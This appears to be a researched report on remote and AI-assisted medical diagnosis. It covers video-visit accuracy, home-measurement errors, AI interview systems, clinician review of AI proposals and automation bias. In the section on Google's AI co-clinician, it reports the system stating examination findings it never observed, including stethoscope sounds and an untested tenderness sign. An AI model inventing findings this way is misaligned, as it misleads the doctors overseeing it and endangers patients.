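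Sending the sound over the internet only partly solves this. Castillo-Rodenas, Solanas Bacardit and colleagues (2026) tested a service for 200 children with acute illnesses in rural Catalonia in *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model*. A nurse with the child used a camera, a video otoscope for the ears and a digital stethoscope, while a paediatrician watched, listened and gave instructions by video. The same paediatrician then examined the child in person. The video visit picked up only 68% of the respiratory diagnoses. It most often missed bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways that causes wheezing. For the woman with the cough, it therefore matters that the visiting colleague can interpret what he hears.

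When a patient has abdominal pain, the doctor can ask by video where it hurts and watch whether she lies still or keeps changing position. He can also ask her to press on her own abdomen, though patients tend to press gently where it hurts. But he cannot feel whether the muscles tense under his hand, a sign that the lining of the abdomen may be inflamed. In the Catalan study, video was sufficient for only 1 of the 11 children with gastrointestinal complaints, even with the nurse present. If a tool finds signs of possible appendicitis in an online interview, it should therefore send the patient to someone who can examine her in person rather than to a video call.

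Rashes are much easier to assess on camera, and video was sufficient for 20 of the 23 Catalan children with skin complaints. Martyin, Meznerics and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of teledermatology for skin diseases*, pooled 139 studies and found that remote diagnoses matched the in-person or laboratory diagnosis in 76% of cases. Live video did no better than photos sent for later viewing. Dermoscopy, which uses a lighted magnifier held against the skin, did help. For skin cancers, agreement was 80% with it and 67% without it. The overview *Teledermatology* cites four studies in which remote assessment missed fewer than 7% of malignant lesions. These figures mostly concern what a spot or rash looks like. When a patient has a fever and a rash, the doctor urgently needs to know how ill the patient is, which cannot be judged from a photo of the skin.

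### Remote and in-person diagnoses compared

The largest comparison across specialties comes from the Mayo Clinic in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine*, followed 2,393 patients who had a video visit for a new problem and then saw the same department in person within 90 days. The patients had no stethoscopes or other devices at home. Two medical students compared the video and in-person diagnoses, and a senior investigator settled disagreements. The diagnoses matched in 86.9% of cases.

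| Field or type of disease | Diagnoses that matched |
|---|---|
| Cancers and other growths | 96.8% |
| Psychiatry and psychology | 96.0% |
| All specialist care | 88.4% |
| Primary care | 81.3% |
| Ear, nose and throat departments | 77.3% |
| Diseases of the ear | 64.7% |

Agreement was lower when the diagnosis depended on a physical examination, a nerve test or a tissue sample. The odds of agreement also fell by 9% for every ten years of age. The figure for ear diseases is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 42% to 87%.

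A British study from 1975, which Demaerschalk and colleagues cite, helps explain the high average. The patient's history alone led to the right diagnosis in about 82% of new cases, and the physical examination was decisive in only 8%. A doctor can still take a history by video. But the average is a poor guide for patients whose diagnosis depends on the examination, and a service can't always tell in advance who they are.

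The 86.9% agreement is a rough measure of how often video diagnoses are right. Only about a third of the eligible patients came back in person, and those with simple problems may have stayed away, which would make video look worse than it is. But some patients came to the Mayo Clinic with a diagnosis from elsewhere, which probably raised agreement for cancer. The second clinician could also read the notes from the video visit and had test results that the first had lacked. Two in-person assessments do not always agree either. Demaerschalk and colleagues cite a smaller study in which agreement was 75% for telemedicine and 81% for face-to-face care.

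The reviewers judged that 166 of the 313 mismatches could have led to illness or injury, and that 36 did. Six patients with a mismatch had died by six months. The reviewers found that five of the deaths were either unrelated to the video visit or not preventable by an in-person visit. Some of the harm in primary care might have been avoidable, and Demaerschalk and colleagues suggest that primary care services bring patients in sooner when the likely disease needs a hands-on examination.

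Newer and smaller studies give similar or lower figures. In the Catalan study, 78.2% of diagnoses matched, not counting 35 of the 200 children. Video sufficed for 64.5% of all the children, but Castillo-Rodenas and colleagues counted a visit as sufficient only if its diagnosis was correct, so the perfect agreement within that group means little. *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care* describes a trial in rural Indian clinics in which 104 patients had both kinds of consultation in random order. The diagnoses matched in 74% of cases and the treatments in 80%, which suggests that some diagnostic disagreements did not change treatment.

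Extra equipment helps less than one might expect. In *Clinical Validation of a Video-Otoscopy-Based Medical Device for the Remote Diagnosis*, remote specialists who viewed images from a smartphone otoscope agreed with the on-site diagnosis in 79 of 103 patients. For muscle and joint problems, the examiner's training may matter. *A Risk Management Framework for Triadic Telemedicine (RMFTT)* reports high agreement when physiotherapists did the assessment, but little evidence on surgeons and primary care doctors.

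### Errors in home measurements

Home devices provide measurements in place of some of the missing signs, and a decision support tool can use these numbers directly. Most home-measurement errors produce plausible values, so a range check that can catch unit errors in laboratory results will not catch them.

#### Oxygen readings

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it and estimates how much of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. During the pandemic, England's health service gave oximeters to patients at home and told them to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower, and to go to the emergency department if it was 92% or lower.

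Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models from this scheme on 903 intensive-care patients. They compared over 11,000 readings with arterial blood tests and measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument. At the same true oxygen level, the average reading was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

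Even one point can change the advice when a reading lies close to a cut-off, as many do. Among patients whose true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the worst model showed more than 94% in 26.9% of readings for light skin and 62.2% for dark skin. Across models, the gap between the two groups ranged from 5 to 35 percentage points. False alarms were less common with darker skin because the upward shift that hides low oxygen also prevents unnecessary warnings.

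Suppose the woman with the cough has dark skin and a true oxygen level of 92%, but her oximeter shows 95%. A rule-based tool with a cut-off at 94% does not send her for help. A probabilistic tool lowers the odds of serious lung disease. A language model may write "oxygen level normal" in the summary, which gives the remote doctor a reason to worry less about her breathing.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the reading for patients with dark skin would not correct the error, because it varies with the oximeter model and the true oxygen level. A higher cut-off would catch more ill patients but also cause more false alarms. Martin and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the trend than to a single reading, particularly for patients with darker skin. A fall from 98% to 95% in a day warrants a call even though both readings are above the cut-off.

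The size of the skin-tone error at home is uncertain. Intensive-care patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can increase it. Another intensive-care study, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no clear effect of skin tone, though it could not rule out a small one. Random error was the larger concern in that study, and two of the three oximeters did not meet US guidance from 2013. Readings were also more likely to be too high in older patients and when the true oxygen level was low. Whether or not skin tone affects the reading, a single reassuring number is weak evidence that a breathless patient is safe at home. The same doubts apply to phones and watches that measure oxygen. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* tested healthy volunteers and provides no data on people with poor circulation.

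#### Blood pressure cuffs

A blood pressure cuff that is too small gives too high a reading because it needs more pressure to stop the blood flow in the arm (*Investigation and management of resistant hypertension*). In a trial described in I.M. Matters' *Wrong-sized blood pressure cuffs give inaccurate results, trial finds* (2023), 195 adults in Baltimore had their blood pressure taken with cuffs of different sizes in random order. A cuff one size too small raised the upper (systolic) value by an average of 4.8 mmHg, and one a size too large lowered it by 3.6 mmHg (Trivedi, Chapman and colleagues, *Attention to blood pressure cuff sizes is important*, 2025). The error was much larger for some patients, with the trial's overestimates ranging from 4 to 20 mmHg (Schwenk, *size matters at least for blood pressure cuffs*).

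Home blood pressure monitors usually come with one cuff. Trivedi and colleagues calculated that the standard size, for arms of 22 to 32 centimetres, does not fit 48% of Australian adults and 60% of those with high blood pressure, the group most likely to measure at home. They estimated arm size from body weight, so the percentages are approximate.

A patient whose true systolic pressure is 137 may therefore see 142 on the screen. That is above the usual limit of 140, so a tool may propose a stronger drug that the patient doesn't need. Averaging a week of readings reduces random variation but not this error, because the same cuff adds roughly the same amount each time. The tool should ask for the patient's arm size and the cuff's range before it uses any readings. *Investigation and management of resistant hypertension* also warns that monitors more than four years old may be inaccurate, so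 it is worth asking how old the monitor is too.

#### Missing readings

Remote monitoring also fails when no data arrive. *Mobile Health in Remote Patient Monitoring for Chronic Diseases* (El-Rashidy, El-Sappagh and colleagues, 2021) describes interference between sensors and delays in transmission, and warns that imprecise data lead decision support to wrong decisions. Patients also stop measuring, sometimes because they feel well and sometimes because they are too ill to get out of bed. If the tool carries yesterday's value forward, a deteriorating patient appears stable. A missed reading should therefore prompt a message or a call, and the summary should show when the patient took each measurement and with which device. The same applies to continuous signals from wearable sensors, which can also affect whether the law treats the software as a medical device.

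### An AI that sees and hears the patient

Software that can process video and sound could pick up some of the signs lost in a text interview. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tests AI co-clinician, a research system Google built for this. One part of the system talks to the patient and interprets the video and sound. A second part keeps track of symptoms and possible diagnoses and sends the first instructions on what to ask or examine next.

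The test had 120 video encounters, 30 each with primary care physicians, AI co-clinician, the same system without its planning part, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Ten internal medicine residents played the patients in 20 invented cases. They had to show some signs unprompted and others only when asked to perform a movement. They also graded each encounter afterwards.

| Score out of 100 | Physicians | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
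|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 84 | 73 | 36 |
| Past medical history | 93 | 39 | 13 |
| Triage | 92 | 92 | 55 |
| Physical examination | 73 | 51 | 18 |
| Asking about warning signs | 87 | 67 | 20 |
| Treatment steps | 88 | 69 | 43 |

The 84 and 73 for differential diagnosis are average ratings of about 4.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, converted to percentages, not shares of correct diagnoses. The bottom four rows show points scored on a checklist written for each case. With only 30 encounters per arm, the confidence intervals for the two diagnosis scores overlap.

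AI co-clinician matched the physicians in triage but did much worse at examining the patient and asking about warning signs. Without its planning component, its examination score fell from 51 to 9. Unlike any text interview, it was able to notice that a patient was using an asthma inhaler wrongly and correct the technique, and to guide another patient through an arm movement that revealed a shoulder injury. But it also told a patient to "follow my finger", although it has no body, and failed to screen a depressed patient for self-harm.

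Most worryingly, the system sometimes reported findings it had never observed, including sounds that can only be heard with a stethoscope. In a case of pancreatitis, the actor pointed to the navel, but the system located the pain higher up and inferred a sign of tenderness that nobody had tested for. Such findings fit the suspected disease, so a doctor reading the summary has little reason to doubt them. Shah and colleagues recommend that systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred.

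The figures may overstate the AI's performance, since residents follow examination instructions more precisely than most patients and describe symptoms in medical terms. They could not produce real wheezing or a real rash. The physicians may also have had an advantage, because they knew researchers were observing them and the actors knew when they were talking to a physician. Google funded the study, and its staff built the system. The encounters took place between October 2025 and February 2026, so newer models may do better.

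### Home visits and hospital at home

A visiting clinician can press on the abdomen, listen to the chest and repeat a doubtful measurement with the right equipment, which a doctor on a video call cannot do. Hospital-at-home programmes organise such visits for patients who would otherwise be on a ward. In the trial described in *Hospital-Level Care at Home for Adults Living in Rural Settings*, a hospital doctor saw each patient in person on admission and then remotely every day, with a clinician in the home to help. Nurses visited twice a day at the US sites, while paramedics at the Canadian site visited once a day and again, in person or by video, if needed.

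A decision-support tool could monitor the measurements between visits. If the oxygen level of the woman with pneumonia fell overnight, the tool would flag the change, the nurse would repeat the reading and listen to her chest, and the remote doctor would decide whether she should go to the hospital.

Levine, Paz and colleagues (2022), in *Remote vs In-home Physician Visits for Hospital-Level Care at Home*, tested whether the doctor in such a programme can work remotely. They randomly assigned 172 patients to remote or in-home doctor visits. There were 6.8 adverse events per 100 patients with remote visits and 3.9 with in-home visits. The difference met the trial's standard for "noninferior", which means that remote care was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, but does not show that the two are equally safe. In the remote group, 19% of patients needed a doctor to come to the home,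 so the result supports a remote service that can send a doctor, not a purely remote one.

At first sight, hospital at home compares very favourably with ordinary hospital care. *Outcomes Associated With Hospital at Home vs Traditional Inpatient Stay* (Vakkalanka, Young and colleagues, 2026) matched 4,174 hospital-at-home patients aged 65 or over with 11,697 similar patients on US wards.

| Outcome | Hospital at home | Hospital ward |
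|---|---|---|
| Died during the stay | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Moved to intensive care | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Emergency visit within 30 days | 8.8% | 10.0% |

Treatment at home is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference in deaths. Programmes choose patients who are stable enough to be at home, and the insurance data used to match patients include diagnoses and earlier hospital stays but not how ill someone looked that day. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* cites a review of hospital at home for older adults that found little or no difference in deaths after six months, a more believable result. Evidence on readmissions is mixed. Of 13 studies in *Factors Associated With Length of Stay and Readmission Rates*, seven linked ordinary hospital care to more readmissions, while others found the opposite. Hospital at home appears about as safe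 as a ward for carefully selected patients, but this finding does not extend to everyone a tool might suggest keeping at home.

Hospital-at-home programmes must be able to return patients to hospital. *Real-world outcomes from 2,905 episodes of hospital at home care* reports that 14% of patients returned during their care, often because of symptoms or remote monitoring.

Remote consultations can also reduce the number of visits doctors have to make. In specialised palliative care at home, doctors attended a median of 9% of home visits in the group with telemedicine and 15% in the group without it, according to *More than 3 years of teleconsultations*.

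None of these studies compared home-care teams with and without decision support, so they do not show what a tool adds. The closest evidence comes from emergency care. *The Role of Telemedicine in Emergency Department Triage and Patient Care* includes a study in which remote doctors could consult decision support in the record before the patient saw a doctor in person. Agreement between the remote and in-person doctors was only modest (a kappa of 0.386, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). All the remote doctors had the software, so its effect cannot be separated from that of distance. A useful study in a home programme would compare teams with and without the tool to see whether it helps them recognise deteriorating patients earlier without sending more stable ones back to the hospital.

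## How remote clinicians review the tool's proposals

In the invented case, the remote doctor reads the tool's proposal before the woman receives any treatment, so he can still reject it. In some other services, a physician watches the patient's conversation with the software as it happens, and in others a clinician opens the file only after the patient has acted on the advice. The timing of the review determines which errors the reviewer can prevent and how much of a clinician's time each patient takes.

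### During, before or after

In live supervision, a clinician watches the conversation and can stop it. In asynchronous review, the tool finishes the interview and writes its notes, and no advice takes effect until a clinician has checked them. In retrospective review, a clinician checks all or a sample of the tool's decisions after they have taken effect.

| Form of review | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can still change |
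|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Each message as it appears | The conversation itself, and anything the patient has misunderstood |
| Asynchronous review | The transcript or a summary, with the proposed diagnosis and treatment | The diagnosis, the treatment and what the patient is told |
| Retrospective review | The finished file, sometimes with later test results | The patient's follow-up, and the tool's behaviour with later patients |

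If a patient types that she takes "a blood thinner" and the tool doesn't ask which one, a live supervisor can ask her immediately. An asynchronous reviewer who notices the gap has to call her. A retrospective reviewer may find that she has already been given an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and can then only check whether she has bled and have the question added for the next patient.

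Live supervision occupies a clinician for as long as the patient is typing, which makes it hard to use outside studies. Some services have tried looser supervision. Mo, a chatbot run by the telehealth company Alan, assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who has 15 minutes to rate each reply and can edit it or take over. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the number of clinicians still limits how many patients such a service can handle. Utah's prescription pilots begin with asynchronous review and later move to retrospective review.

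### Live supervision in Boston

In the Boston clinic study of AMIE, seven internal medicine physicians took turns as supervisors. The patient shared their screen on a video call, and the supervisor watched with camera and microphone off. Brodeur and colleagues gave the supervisors four reasons to stop a chat: a risk that someone would be harmed, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm from the conversation, or a request from the patient. Afterwards the supervisor stayed on the call to answer questions and correct any errors. A different clinician then saw the patient at the booked appointment.

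None of the 100 chats met the criteria for a stop, but supervisors spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's belief that a past operation was still to come.

A hundred chats are also too few to rule out a rare danger. If a problem occurs in none of 100 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). The patients were at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

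Three physicians read each patient's chart eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis to check AMIE's suggestions against. AMIE's list included this diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%), with it in the top three for 75% and in first place for 56%. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98, so in those cases it rested largely on a clinician's judgement. The researchers had sent AMIE's list to the treating clinicians, so some of the agreement may come from clinicians who had read it.

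Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had no access to the health record or a physical examination, which would justify keeping more diagnoses open and proposing more tests. The clinicians had both, as well as AMIE's transcript. Nobody acted on AMIE's plans, which the researchers kept for the comparison.

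The handover was the weakest part of the arrangement. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary before the visit. Among the other 44, 75% found the material helpful and 57% thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE had no link to the clinic's records, so research staff had to email each transcript. A direct link would speed this up, but some clinicians complained instead that the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to prepare for the same patient twice. The share of unread transcripts is uncertain because clinicians returned no survey for 38 of the 98 visits, and those who skipped the survey may also have been more likely to skip the transcript.

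### Asynchronous review of guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested a version of AMIE that leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor. It is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or recommend a test or treatment. A second AI component checks every reply for such advice and, if necessary, rewrites the reply up to three times. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, the system acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss possible diagnoses.

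After the interview, the system writes a four-part note covering what the patient reported, any measurements or observations, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing doctor sees the transcript on the left of the screen, the note in the middle and the message on the right, and can edit everything except the transcript. The doctor then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen.

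For the test, actors played each of 60 scenarios by text three times, once with the AI, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers, like the AI, were not allowed to give advice. Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview. A separate group of physicians rated the notes before and after the reviewers' edits.

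| Result | AI | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The AI did well, although an AI model did the scoring in the second row, and the human interviewers were working in an unfamiliar way, since doctors are used to telling patients what they think. Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing the AI's cases than holding a full consultation by text, but that figure compares two different studies, and typing makes a consultation slow. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the AI's notes than on the human interviewers' notes, probably because the AI wrote more.

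The last row is surprising because the reviewers' edits rarely improved the AI's diagnoses and made them worse in 21.7% of scenarios. Edits also tended to worsen the AI's choice of tests, though they improved its plans for follow-up. In 43.3% of cases, the raters thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately. Reviewers were good at removing details the AI had made up.

Some of this has innocent explanations. An excellent list is easier to make worse than to improve. The reviewers had no training in the task, and several complained in interviews that they could not contact the patient with questions. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good note contains. The result therefore doesn't prove that doctors make good proposals worse in practice, but it does show that a service can't assume a doctor's edits are improvements. Alphabet, Google's parent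 company, funded both AMIE studies.

### Looking back at 461 visits in Los Angeles

Cedars-Sinai Connect is a virtual clinic that the hospital group Cedars-Sinai runs as a joint venture with K Health. Its software combines machine-learning models with rules. It asks the patient an average of 25 questions in five minutes, reads the health record, and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the final decisions. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the software's or the physicians' recommendations were better in 461 of these visits from June and July 2024.

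The software and the physician agreed on everything in 262 of 461 visits (56.8%). Four experienced physicians rated all 199 visits with a disagreement and a random 85 of the others. The researchers weighted this sample to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | AI recommendations | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
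| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, and the rest were equal. The gap was widest for urinary symptoms (40.8% versus 9.2%). Physicians typically erred by, for example, treating a recurrent urinary infection without ordering a urine culture. Physicians did better when the patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the call, or when the diagnosis depended on something they could see, such as bleeding on the surface of the eye. In one case the AI overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was breathless lying down.

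K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted data and helped rate the cases, although researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai led the design and interpretation. The raters could tell which recommendations came from the AI. They read transcripts of the video calls and could not see what the physician had seen. The study did not follow up the patients, so "potentially harmful" reflects the raters' judgement of a decision, not a recorded injury. The sample also excludes 133 cases in which the software's confidence about the need for emergency care was too low for it to make its usual recommendations.

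The most serious gap is that nobody knows whether the physicians read the AI's advice. They had to scroll down to reach it, and the researchers had no information on who did. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), co-author Caroline Goldzweig calls this "the major uncertainty of this study". A physician who prescribed without ordering a culture may have read the suggestion and rejected it, or may never have seen it. The clinic needs to find out why its physicians disagree with good advice if they are reading it, or move the advice up the page if they aren't. The ratings don't show which is happening, or how the AI would do without a physician, since it never handled a visit alone.

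The study's raters spent about 20 minutes on each retrospective review, while the average visit lasted 17.7 minutes. A clinic that reviewed every visit this carefully would spend more time on reviews than on patients, so most will check a sample. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did this with an early version of its decision-support tool. Penda's quality team scored the tool's output in 100 random cases from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to score. No scored output got below a 3, but as with the Boston chats, a sample of that size could miss a fault that affects 1 or 2% of patients.

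### When the advice is wrong

A reviewer who sees the AI's proposal first may stop looking for alternatives. This kind of automation bias was a concern in aviation before medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on how to use AI and question its output. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given recommendations without planted errors, an adjusted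 difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages include the three cases without errors, so the drop in diagnostic reasoning scores in the flawed cases was probably greater than 14 points.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real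 products may err less often than this simulated one, and the early run of correct suggestions made readers more likely to accept the wrong ones, but a service that works well for months builds trust in the same way.

A newer experiment comes closer to a video visit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In randomly chosen consultations, an assistant analysed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% when the assistant was running but the doctor couldn't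 see its output. Chance could explain that difference. One of the three authors works for the assistant's maker.

The doctors behind the 38.8% figure had not seen the assistant's suggestion. They made the same mistake on their own, presumably because the case was misleading. Some of what looks like deference to the software is therefore a shared error, and a service can't count on its doctors to catch the cases the software gets wrong. More information, such as a blood test or a second look at the patient, might solve this, but a more alert reviewer won't.

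Other studies report smaller losses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the accuracy of people reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, though students' accuracy fell by 9.6. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports 62.5% accuracy when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. The most reassuring figures come from pathologists in a randomised crossover trial (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in only 12 of those. Pathologists can check the AI's answer directly against the tissue on the slide, whereas a remote doctor often has only the patient's account, relayed by the tool, to check it against.

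### When clinicians ignore good advice

The opposite failure was at least as common in the one large trial that measured it. Penda's current tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal, but a red one opens a window they must acknowledge before continuing. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have three years of training and provide much of the country's primary care.

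An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These clinicians had to acknowledge the advice, whereas the physicians at Cedars-Sinai may never have seen it. However, the panel judged from documents, while the clinicians had the patient in the room and knew which drugs were in stock and what the patient could afford. Clinicians may therefore have had good, unrecorded reasons for some of the responses the panel considered unjustified.

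Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in treatment failure between the group with the tool (2.2%) and the group without it (2.0%). This could be partly because clinicians did not always follow the tool's advice, but most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so any tool would have had little room to improve outcomes. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the findings may not apply to richer countries with higher standards of care.

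One reason clinicians ignore advice is alert fatigue. After seeing many warnings that don't matter, they begin to dismiss the important ones too. Korom and colleagues describe how easily this happens. In early tests, AI Consult showed a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing. The alerts were reasonable, but nobody at a busy clinic could act on all of them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A programming fault also caused a loop in which acknowledging one red alert triggered another check, and sometimes another alert, before the clinician had finished typing.

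The timing of the check also matters. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to the next. A telemedicine service has the same problem if its warning appears after the doctor has told the patient what to take, which can easily happen if the warning is triggered when the doctor signs the order.

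### Remedies and their measured effect

Training is the most obvious remedy, but physicians in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible after 20 hours of it. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises this study and several others on doctors who work with AI.

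Links to sources are a more promising kind of explanation because the doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

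Physicians followed the AI more often when they thought a citation supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Those who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one in 76.9% of cases when they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% when they didn't. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases when the AI's seemed supported, and in 23 of 25 when it didn't. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Still, confirming that a source backs the proposal doesn't show that the proposal suits the patient, because the tool can cite a genuine guideline that doesn't apply to them.

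A warning is easier to add than any of these measures. The experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* supports telling people in advance that the AI makes mistakes. The participants were 175 university students who sorted pictures of invented tissue samples, so the experiment does not show whether doctors would still heed such a warning after seeing it for months.

Doctors could also write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as either the first or the second opinion. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. The order can still matter for safety, because a doctor who has written down an answer can compare it with the AI's, and the service gets a record of how often the AI changed the doctor's mind.

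The best-documented way to keep clinicians from ignoring advice is to interrupt them less and actively support their use of the tool. Clinicians had to click to open the first version of Penda's tool, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The later version runs in the background and checks every visit. In a study of 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who had this version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and the effect grew once Penda began to actively encourage its use. The share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, co-wrote the study.

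### How many errors get through

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether doctors read the files. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 20 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor who reads a file with an error in it notices the error 70% of the time. The number that reaches patients is:

errors that pass = errors made × (1 − share of files read × share of errors caught)

If the doctor reads every file and catches 70% of the errors, 20 × (1 − 0.70) = 6 of the 20 errors pass. If the doctor reads only 73% of the files, the share in the Boston surveys, 20 × (1 − 0.73 × 0.70), or about 10, pass. The table also includes a less attentive doctor who catches only half as many errors.

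| Files read | Errors caught when read | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 73% | 35% | about 15 |
| All | 35% | 13 |
| 73% | 70% | about 10 |
| All | 70% | 6 |

With these numbers, halving the doctor's attention is worse than leaving a quarter of the files unread. A service that pushes its doctors to open every file may gain little if that makes them read each one faster.

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the files. A service whose doctors can't read every file can let fewer errors through by choosing which files to skip. Suppose it sorts files by risk, so that the 73% its doctors read contain 19 of the 20 errors. Then about 7 errors pass instead of 10.

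Doctors can also change a correct proposal into a wrong one, which this example has so far ignored. When the doctor reads every file, he or she catches 14 errors. If the doctor also makes more than 14 of the 980 correct proposals wrong, or about 1.4%, the review does more harm than good, assuming that all errors are equally serious.

That threshold drops as tools improve. If the tool errs in 2 cases per 1,000 and the doctor still catches 70% of those errors, the review prevents 1.4 errors per 1,000 cases. It does net harm if the doctor wrongly changes more than about 0.14% of correct proposals. The doctor also has to read about 700 files for each error caught, compared with 71 before, and it's hard to stay alert for such rare errors.

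### Safeguard or formality

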